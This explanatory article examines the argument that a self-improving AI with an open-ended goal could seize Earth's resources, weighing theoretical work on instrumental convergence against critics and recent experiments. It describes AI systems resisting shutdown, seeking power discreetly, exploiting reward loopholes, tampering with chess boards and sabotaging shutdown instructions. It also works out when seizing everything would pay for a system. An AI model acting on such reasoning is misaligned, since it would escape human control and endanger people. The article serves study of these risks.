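# Existential risk from runaway resource acquisition by self-improving AI

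## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Existential risk from runaway resource acquisition is the possibility that a highly capable AI system, in pursuit of some goal, takes over so much energy, matter and industry that it leaves no room for people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defined an existential disaster as an event that causes "the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Read literally, this definition could exclude a disaster in which machines outlive humanity, because the machines would also be intelligent and come from Earth. Writers on AI risk usually mean that people die out or lose their future for good, whatever the machines go on to do.

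Malice plays no part in the argument. A city that paves over a wetland has nothing against frogs.

The argument depends heavily on what kind of goal the optimiser has. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that best achieve some measurable goal. The goal is open-ended if more resources can always help achieve it better, as with "produce as many as possible". It is satiable if resources beyond a limited amount add almost nothing, as with "produce a thousand".

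### The eight premises

1. An AI system pursues an open-ended goal.
2. That goal gives the system a motive to acquire energy, matter, money and computing power, and to keep itself running. These are instrumental goals, meaning things wanted because they help achieve a further goal.
3. AI improves until it far exceeds human ability, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so accelerate their own progress.
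4. The system gains control of physical production: mines, power plants, factories, robots.
5. Industry replicates fast. A self-replicating system is a machine, or a whole set of factories, that can make a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. Once machines can build more machines without human labour, production could grow very quickly, which is an industrial explosion.
6. There is enough energy to keep that growth going.
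7. People do not resist effectively. They reach loss of control, where they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system.
8. The side effects of the expansion kill people.

The goal, the motive and the growth in ability are claims about AI, and the evidence for them comes from decision theory and from experiments on models. Replication speed and energy supply are engineering questions that someone could study without knowing anything about AI, by asking how long a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it, or how many different machines it takes to build one machine. Human resistance is a political question that depends on who owns the factories, whether governments notice in time, and whether rivals can agree to stop. Control of production is partly engineering and partly politics, since it depends on robotics and on how much owners and officials choose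 to hand over. The lethal side effects are also a mixture, because they have physical causes but somebody could still decide to set aside part of the Earth for people.

All eight steps have to hold for this particular route to end in disaster. If each had a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 43 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would have a 0.4 percent chance. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and this kind of multiplication can easily mislead. The steps depend on one another. A system far beyond human ability would find it easier to acquire factories and defeat resistance, so anyone who accepts the growth in ability should raise the odds of the later steps. One can also make the product as low as one likes by dividing the story into more steps.

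The engineering premises can hold without a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. A company or state trying to maximize output might drive the same expansion with perfectly obedient machines.

### Minsky's machine and Bostrom's paperclips

The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* attributes the older of the two famous examples to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In that example, a machine designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture related to how often prime numbers occur, might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job.

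That attribution is second-hand. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. For a fuller discussion, it refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length text by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that is probably the first printed version. The entry's scenario is also larger in scale than Minsky's. The machine turns all the matter in the Solar System into "computronium", matter arranged to compute, and exterminates humanity along the way. Minsky certainly did print a more general warning in his 1984 epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, where the "ultimate risk" is that people will build programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful.

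The paperclip example comes from a short paper by Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which uses it twice. The first use illustrates how arbitrary a machine's goal could be. A system might have the sole goal of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and might resist any attempt to change that goal. The second illustrates an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal, and the system converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

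Most of the eight premises are already in that paper in some form. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to improve its own hardware and source code, and thought the step up from human level might take days. He listed self-reproducing space probes among the technologies it would soon develop, and thought the first superintelligence could quite possibly thwart any opposition. He gave no figures for energy or the speed of factories, and called the whole thing a cartoonish sketch. He concluded that people should build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers such as war with advanced nanotechnology.

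Bostrom later gave the first two premises a more philosophical form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would tend to want the same means.

The goal of making as many paperclips as possible has no end point, while the goal of finding a mathematical proof seems to be met once the machine has the proof. A machine looking for a proof has an obvious use for the whole Earth only if the problem is too hard for the computers it already has.

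### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. By then dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the result.

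The problem was solved without a machine taking over the Earth. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, noted that the same problem appears in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI given the task of solving it converts the Solar System into computing hardware.

One assumption in Minsky's story, that the problem would need a planet's worth of computers, turned out to be false. The proof did not test the more important assumption, about what a system would do if it did need them and were free to get them. Alpöge directed Claude's work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guiding the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude "far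 outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, likewise attributes the result to patient prompting of an unreleased model. Nobody had given Claude an open-ended goal and the means to buy hardware, and the task had a natural end. The proof is therefore very weak evidence against the premises about motive and control.

It is much better evidence about ability. Mowshowitz recounts that in July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a solution in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Williams reports that a panel of forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, the set that includes this one, by the end of the year.

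People disagree about what the proof implies. Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might go further. He reasoned that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams suggested that this kind of intelligence might not reach far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Josh Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepted that AI research would soon speed up, but thought it lucky that superhuman research had arrived before broad autonomy in the real world.

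Yudkowsky and Snider are discussing different links in the argument, and both could be right. Computers can score much AI research, just as they can check proofs, so the result makes rapid improvement in AI more likely, but it has little bearing on who runs the factories.

### Watts and doublings

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts (joules per second). An LED bulb uses about 10 watts and a kettle about 2,000. Humanity uses about 19 terawatts, which is 19 trillion or 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Divided among about 8 billion people, that is a little more than one kettle running continuously for each person.

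Power is a good measure of runaway industry because every mine, factory and computer needs it, whatever it produces. The available power also has known limits. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 9,000 times what people use. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 20 trillion times what people use.

Those ratios look unreachable, and with steady additions they would be. Exponential growth is different, because the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. The doubling time is the time in which it becomes twice as large. If power use starts at P₀ and has a doubling time of T years, then after t years it is

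P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, thirteen by about 8,000 and forty-four by nearly 18 trillion. Dividing a ceiling by the starting power gives the factor by which power must grow to reach it. The number of doublings in that factor, multiplied by the doubling time, is the time growth takes to reach the ceiling.

| Level | Power in watts | Doublings from today | Date if doubling takes 1 year | Date if doubling takes 30 years |
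|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 2039 | about 2420 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 2070 | about 3350 |

Both doubling times are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. Doubling every thirty years corresponds to growth of about 2.3 percent a year, which is within the range of ordinary economic growth. Doubling every year is the kind of growth an industrial explosion would involve, though how fast fully automated industry could double is disputed. The dates also hold only if nothing slows the growth, and real growth usually meets some bottleneck.

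The doubling time matters far more than the other numbers. About 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth reflects back into space, but excluding that light would lower the ceiling by only half a doubling. The starting point has a larger effect, because an AI system would not begin with all the energy humanity uses. If it began with a single large data centre using a gigawatt (a billion watts), it would need 14 more doublings to match present human use, which would add 14 years in the fast case and four centuries in the slow one.

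Exponential growth also leaves little time for a response, because most of the increase comes at the end. In the one-year case, industry's power use after ten years would still be only about 11 percent of the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. It would reach 100 percent just over three years later.

### Three outcomes that people run together

A single sentence in Bostrom's paperclip example describes factories spreading from the Earth into space. The outcomes it combines need very different amounts of power and would have different consequences for anyone alive at the time.

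Damage to the Earth's surface has the fewest requirements. It could become lethal well before the thirteenth doubling, because all the energy that industry uses eventually becomes waste heat, which the planet must radiate into space. Mines and factories would also compete with farms for land and water. Such damage could kill everyone even if no machine ever left the planet.

The next 31 doublings would come from using the Solar System, ending with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light. Whether people could survive a swarm is a separate question from whether machines could build it. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a swarm could leave the Earth's share alone and lose almost no energy. People's survival therefore depends partly on whether an optimiser with an open-ended goal would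 give up even that much.

The table no longer applies once expansion reaches other stars. Suppose an industry with a one-year doubling time has just reached the Sun's whole output. A year later it would need a second sun, but the nearest other star is more than four light-years away. From then on the speed of light limits growth, because the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, far slower than doubling every year. This stage would probably change little for people on Earth, since the earlier stages would already have determined whether they survived. It matters mainly to those who care what happens to the rest of the galaxy.

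## Why a system with an open-ended goal would seek more resources

More money, energy and computing power help with almost any project. The case for runaway resource acquisition starts from this observation, and people disagree about how much follows from it. It might apply to most goals or only to open-ended ones, and it might predict only ordinary acquisition, such as a company buying supplies.

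### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in a conference talk in March 2008. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he claims that even a robot built to play chess would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful.

He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Such a system would try to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps for as long as the system runs. But a careless edit could change the goal, and the system would then do the wrong thing by its present standards for the rest of its existence. So before editing itself, it would make its goal explicit as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

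Omohundro relied on the economic theorem that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximized expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling between them and never end up better off. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that a rival currently exploits. Omohundro argued that a system that could inspect its own structure would look for all such inconsistencies in advance, and so move toward perfect economic rationality.

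A system with an open-ended goal, such as winning at chess, would seek more space, time, matter and energy because these help with almost any goal. If its only goal is to win at chess, it has no reason to avoid harming people as it gathers these resources. It would also protect its utility function, since a future version with other goals would not serve its present ones, and protect itself, since a chess robot without power cannot win games. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies drives, meaning that a system will have them unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

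The economic theorem only weakly supports this argument, since many very capable people have inconsistent preferences. As Bostrom noted, an agent that does not expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by holding them, and may save effort by not correcting them.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's own argument assumes less. It requires only that advanced systems have goals that extend some way into the future and reason well about how to achieve them, not that they all end up with the same design. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good reason to fill in a tax return without feeling any urge to do so.

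Bostrom thought a machine would have reason to keep acquiring resources beyond a modest level even if it had no use for social status, which motivates much human accumulation. The value of resources depends on what one can make with them, and mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. Technology also makes resources easier to acquire. Once someone can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from materials it finds, one successful launch would be enough to acquire a large part of the observable universe. Resources of only marginal value would then be worth collecting.

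Even a local goal could lead to expansion. A system whose goal concerned only its home planet could still use resources from the rest of space to build computers that work out the best use of that planet, and to build fortifications around it.

Bostrom included a condition that people often leave out, which is that an agent may find accumulating resources not worth the effort if it lacks technology that makes this easy or has rivals of similar strength. His argument is strongest for a system that already faces no serious opposition. This links the second of the eight premises, about motive, to the later ones about control and resistance, because a weaker system has less reason to seize resources.

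### A universe divided into regions

Some people found all this obvious and others found it preposterous, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of it. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions, judged by the state in which each one ends up:

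U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in its utility function is the same whatever happens there. If the agent is indifferent to region h, where people live, would it leave h alone?

The argument depends on what the paper calls a cheap lunch, a plan that may need resources up front but returns all of them and more. The paper's example is a solar panel, which eventually collects more energy than it took to make. Let u be the best result the agent can get in regions other than h without any extra resources. If a cheap lunch in h would provide enough resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from h.

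A little concern for h does not change this. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of h. The agent still takes from h whenever

value of the plan elsewhere > u + Δ

So it leaves the region alone only if its goal places enough value there, or if taking the resources costs more than they yield.

An agent that values region h may still not help the people in it. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit, and its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to h, it burns essentially every bit there. If it cares about h, it sets many of the bits to 1 and burns the rest, which also destroys whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred.

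Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer some well-known reassurances. The agent in the model trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would, so being clever does not ensure that it will prefer trade to robbery. It can also take resources from both space and the Earth, so the abundance of energy in space does not ensure that it will leave the Earth alone. It would take the Earth's resources if it gained more than it used up in taking them.

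The model's weakness is its assumption that the agent foresees the result of every action, which the paper concedes is close to assuming omniscience. The model also places the agent outside its universe, so there is no natural way to represent people switching it off. The theorems describe what an agent would do if taking resources were safe, and leave out the possibility that it tries and fails.

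### Optimal policies and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes to examine how many goals would make it worthwhile to seek power. These processes are the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Each process has a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.

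They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s it is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − r(s)]

where V(s) is the most discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, r(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for simply being there, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

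The theorems use "most" reward functions in a technical sense. A statement holds for most reward functions if, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its rewards among the states favour the statement as oppose it. For example, if an agent can settle permanently in any of a thousand states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward, then shutdown is the best place to settle in only one of every thousand shuffles. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore usually avoid shutdown.

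A similar result applies to a choice between two branches. If one branch offers a copy of everything the other offers, and more, most reward functions favour the larger branch. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. Whatever reward function replaces the score, most ways of shuffling its rewards among game states make it better for the player to avoid immediate capture by the ghosts.

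These theorems are about keeping options open, and they cover only exactly optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The optimal move can lead to less power than another available move. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. When rewards are random, the move toward less power is optimal two times out of three.

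Some of the gaps have since narrowed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later work that extends the results to some policies that are not optimal and to agents that learn their own goals. It also warns that trainers who punish visible power-seeking might teach a system to seek power discreetly, because power often leads to results that earn reward.

### Gallow's random desires

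The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow first objects to Bostrom's inference from the claim that resources would be valuable to the claim that agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow replies that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Predicting whether an agent will pursue something requires knowing what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, and what else it could do.

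He then tests the thesis directly by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia and picking her desires at random, so that no possible state of the world is more likely to please her than any other. He proves that in a single choice between two actions, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is taking over the Earth's factories and the second is not doing so.

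With more than two actions, some biases do appear. Sia leans toward actions with less uncertain results. In one example with three actions, she chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent, and the less an action leaves to chance, the more likely she is to choose it. She also leans toward keeping her present desires and toward choices that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no bias toward survival, self-improvement or resources as such, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default.

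Gallow and Turner can both be right, largely because they count different things as outcomes. In Turner's model, an agent cares about which states it visits, and two routes can lead to the same state. Gallow allows Sia to care about everything, including the route. She might want to calculate digits of pi and also hate to interrupt the calculation to conquer anything. If every history of the world has its own independent random value, a history with more factories has no advantage.

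But developers don't choose a system's values over whole histories at random. The runaway argument assumes an open-ended goal, which ranks histories by output, regardless of how that output is produced. Gallow's result seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead to resource-seeking. It weakens the narrower claim about open-ended goals much less, though it raises the question of why anyone should expect an AI system to have one.

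### Thorstad on the size of the ambition

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The case for existential risk needs the third claim. Thorstad says that many statements of instrumental convergence amount only to the first, and that the leading arguments for the third do not establish it.

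A person who would find money useful might still not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), one of the most careful statements of the worry, describes "instrumental incentives" to gain power, and other things the agent wants can outweigh an incentive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people abroad.

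In the regions model, however, the modest weight an agent gives to people is the Δ in the inequality, and it protects them only if it exceeds what the agent could gain by using their resources elsewhere. With an open-ended goal and good technology, that gain could be enormous. A state, by contrast, has limited uses for its neighbour's land and would probably lose a great deal in a war over it.

Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorems are more technical. The first is that the theorems support the wrong step in the argument. An agent bent on takeover would certainly resist shutdown, but the theorems do not show that agents are bent on takeover. An agent could also seek power, in Turner's sense, for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

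His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can wander among them counting sheep, but it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has a silly and easy cure, or a sophisticated agent would see that all those states amount to the same thing, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

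The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it actually has. Suppose it values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. It would choose shutdown, even though most ways of shuffling those numbers among the outcomes would make it avoid shutdown. The shuffles matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them, and training, like an upbringing, favours some values over others. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and his good behaviour isn't a matter of luck just because there are many other crimes he might commit.

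Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that some shuffles may be more likely in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems therefore can't be used to calculate the probability of disaster, but they do help explain the effects of a designer's error. If a designer leaves most of what matters out of a goal, that goal will usually give the agent a reason to keep its options open. A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown has to build that in deliberately.

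Thorstad doubts that modern systems would make such crude errors. He gave the language model GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. A chat reply is weak evidence of what an agent with access to laboratories would do, but it counts against the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand the request.

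### Systems without a fixed goal

Every argument so far depends on the system being an optimiser with a stable goal, which a trained system may not be. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, which could leave it with a set of habits that no single utility function describes. Gallow asks why a machine that plays chess and manages someone's finances should want anything at all.

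*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a system's open-ended goal could change before the system had acquired many resources.

One reply is that people have commercial reasons to build the kind of system the argument describes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a language model is not much of an agent by itself, but developers can place it inside a larger program that plans how to meet an objective, carries out the plan and corrects it. Such a program can do work that would otherwise require an employee.

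Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reply that if a perfect optimiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, a powerful system that only roughly optimises would probably do the same, provided it could work out how. This seems reasonable for a system that closely approximates an optimiser of one goal, but the argument is much weaker for a system that only resembles an optimiser on the tasks its developers tested. Experiments are needed to find out what present models do when they have the opportunity to acquire resources.

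### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney is the most useful critic for judging the runaway argument because he tries to keep what is true in it. He treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set. Money, energy and computing power come close to the second case, since they make an agent better at nearly anything.

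Real choices are rarely so simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it pick one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first option, because it is then certain to be content, compared with an 11 in 12 chance under the second. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Which option gives an agent more power therefore depends on how easy the agent is to please.

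This uncertainty shrinks when an agent could gain something close to absolute power, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome appeals to agents whether they are easily satisfied or demanding. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already expect to do very well without more power and for cases where the drawbacks of seeking it are too great. He thinks the general argument may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many strong competitors, where none can hope for absolute power.

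### A worked example

Both exceptions depend on the shape of the goal, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Take a satiable goal with utility

u(R) = 1 − e^(−R/R₀)

where R is the amount of resources the system has and R₀ sets the scale of its needs. With nothing, its utility is 0. With R₀ it is 0.63, and beyond that it creeps toward 1 without ever reaching it.

Suppose the system safely holds 10 R₀, and could try to seize everything. Success would bring its utility practically to 1. Failure would leave it with nothing. If p is the chance of failure, the attempt has an expected utility of 1 − p, and staying put has a utility of 1 − e^(−10). The attempt is worth making only if

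p < e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045

which is about 0.0045 percent, or one failure in 22,000 attempts.

For a system with an open-ended goal and linear utility, twice the resources are always twice as good. If all available resources amount to a billion times what it already has, it should try to take them whenever its chance of success is above one in a billion, even if it will almost certainly fail and lose all it has.

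The satiable goal is much less reassuring when the system starts out poor.

| Safe holdings | Utility already secured | Largest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 R₀ | 0.095 | 90% |
| R₀ | 0.63 | 37% |
| 3 R₀ | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 R₀ | 0.99995 | 0.0045% |

A system with a tenth of R₀ would accept a 90% chance of ruin, so the size of R₀ matters a great deal. If a goal could be nearly fulfilled only with a galaxy's worth of matter, it would be mathematically satiable, but a system pursuing it on Earth would behave almost exactly like one with an open-ended goal.

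Even a system that would gain little from having more than 10 R₀ can be dangerous if those resources are not safe. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people will shut the system down and take them away. Because doing nothing is now risky too, seizing everything becomes worthwhile at any failure rate below about 1 percent, more than 200 times the earlier threshold.

### Limited goals as a remedy

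Economists call an agent with a curve like this risk-averse, because it turns down gambles that are favourable on average. Building risk aversion into an AI system therefore looks attractive, and the example shows that it would work when the system has plenty of resources for its purposes and good reason to expect to keep them. But a risk-averse system that regards people as the main risk might act against them for safety.

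Discounting the future could also limit how much a system seeks resources. If it values each day's results at half those of the day before, something a month away counts for about a billionth as much as the same thing today, and a factory that takes a month to produce as much as went into building it isn't worth building. Milder discounting has little effect. If industrial output doubles every year, growth remains worthwhile unless the system values a unit of output next year at less than half a unit this year. Bostrom analyzed expansion into space, where growth eventually becomes much slower than exponential, and found that discounting need not stop it there either. Discounting reduces the present value of what a future probe would gather, but it reduces the present value of the resources needed to send the probe by the same factor.

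A different approach is to make the system try less hard. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that agents could satisfice, or accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficer doesn't need to take over the world to make a thousand paperclips, but nothing rules out a takeover, since that plan would also be good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one reliable way to satisfice is to build a powerful optimiser to do the job.

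The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser to deal with this problem. It starts with the actions a person might plausibly take and the probability of each, then ranks them by how well they serve the goal. It picks at random from the top slice, say the best 1 percent, in proportion to the original probabilities. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person, so if a person would do something ruinous once in ten million decisions, the quantiliser would do it at most once in 100,000. But a system that makes millions of decisions could still do something ruinous, and developers who want better results will be tempted to choose a thinner slice, which would weaken the limit.

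An optimiser might still have a use for unlimited resources even with the most obvious remedy, which is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips instead of as many as possible. Bostrom reached this conclusion by considering a goal of 32 paperclips. Suppose a system gets a utility of 1 if there are exactly 1,000 paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes them, counts them and is 99.9 percent sure of the total. A second count with better instruments might raise that to 99.99 percent, and a third to 99.999. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but still adds some. If using resources has no downside for the system and it has nothing better to do, it will keep building instruments, and perhaps defences to prevent anyone from taking a paperclip.

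A penalty for using resources would stop the system from counting indefinitely. If each count reduced utility by 0.00001, the system would still gain from a second and third count, which add 0.0009 and 0.00009, but not from a fourth, which would add only 0.000009. It is difficult to write a penalty that covers everything the system causes to happen, including what other machines do on its behalf.

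Risk also limits the capped system. If its remaining doubt about meeting its goal is one in a million, a takeover could improve its prospects only if the chance of the takeover failing were less than one in a million. The motive to gather more resources would be weak, and it would matter mainly if the system were strong enough to act with almost no danger to itself.

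## Resource-seeking and runaway optimisation in today's AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are mostly language models. Developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as writing code. When a language model runs as an agent that can execute commands, sometimes for days, it has opportunities to take things it wasn't given, such as computing time or a password.

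If an agent takes resources it wasn't given, there are at least three possible explanations. It might have a lasting desire for resources, which the runaway argument depends on. It might be taking a shortcut on its task, and would drop the extra access once that stopped helping. Or it might be imitating text, since its training documents include stories about rogue machines and code that criminals wrote. The theft looks much the same in each case, but the agent would act differently afterwards.

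### Language models in a balancing game

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models for runaway optimisation by putting them in text games where taking as much as possible is the wrong strategy. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. They ran ten trials at a time, each lasting 100 steps, and after each step the model could read its current state and reward.

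Both models mostly kept a single randomly fluctuating quantity near its target. With two such quantities, they often failed, pushing one far past its target even as the reward fell. One model took more at each step than at the step before.

Another game offered two goods with diminishing returns and limited total consumption per step, so balancing the two was worth more than concentrating on one. For example, if the value of each good is the square root of the amount consumed and the limit is 10 units, an even split is worth √5 + √5, or about 4.5, while consuming only one good is worth √10, or about 3.2. The models frequently put everything into one good. A hint that balance mattered helped a lot, but some runs still went wrong.

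The models usually played competently for a while before failing, and they rarely recovered. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post on the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest several causes. A model might copy the pattern of its own recent actions, so that one increase leads to another. It might also fall back on a habit of unlimited maximisation picked up in training. Because each run fails at a different step and may favour a different quantity, averages would hide the effect, so they show individual runs. This makes the pattern easy to see, but it is hard to judge how often it occurs.

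These models were poor optimisers of the reward they could see. An agent reasoning the way Omohundro described would have stopped at the target, because going further lowered its score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for instrumental goals. It is more troubling for proposals to make AI safe by giving it satiable goals, since a model can understand a limit, stay within it for fifty steps and then exceed it.

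### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue instrumental goals more often. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios, and another language model judges the answers. With so few scenarios, small differences are weak evidence. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tests whether added instructions can bring out or suppress the behaviour. It treats a gap of a few percentage points as no clear shift and relies only on gaps of tens of points.

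Comparing models from different companies is also a poor way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a better design, comparing checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3, saved at different points in its training. But like other tests of this type, it combines different behaviours and relies on the model's account of what it would do. In one scenario, an AI is helping to organize a climate conference, with the goal of having as much positive impact as possible, and has to explain how it would handle the situation. The judge checks for deception in this scenario, and for resource acquisition or avoiding shutdown in others. A total across all the scenarios could therefore rise without any increase in resource-seeking, and a model's account of what it would do may not match what it does.

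Researchers get clearer results about shortcuts when they train the models themselves. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training models on four games with loopholes that nobody pointed out to the models. They often learned to exploit the loopholes for reward.

What a model learns this way can spread to other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximize its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. Afterwards it was also more selfish in other tests, including one where a player decides how to divide some money. Keeping more of the money is far less serious than taking over factories, but this is one way a shortcut learned on a single task could become a general disposition.

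### Agents with something to take

Experimenters often measure power-seeking through a proxy. In one example from *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), agents playing against a strong chess program sometimes tampered with the board, especially when told they could not win by normal play. Another proxy is whether a model working through maths problems will sabotage an instruction to shut down. Both behaviours are worrying, but an agent that cheats at chess may have no goal beyond the game.

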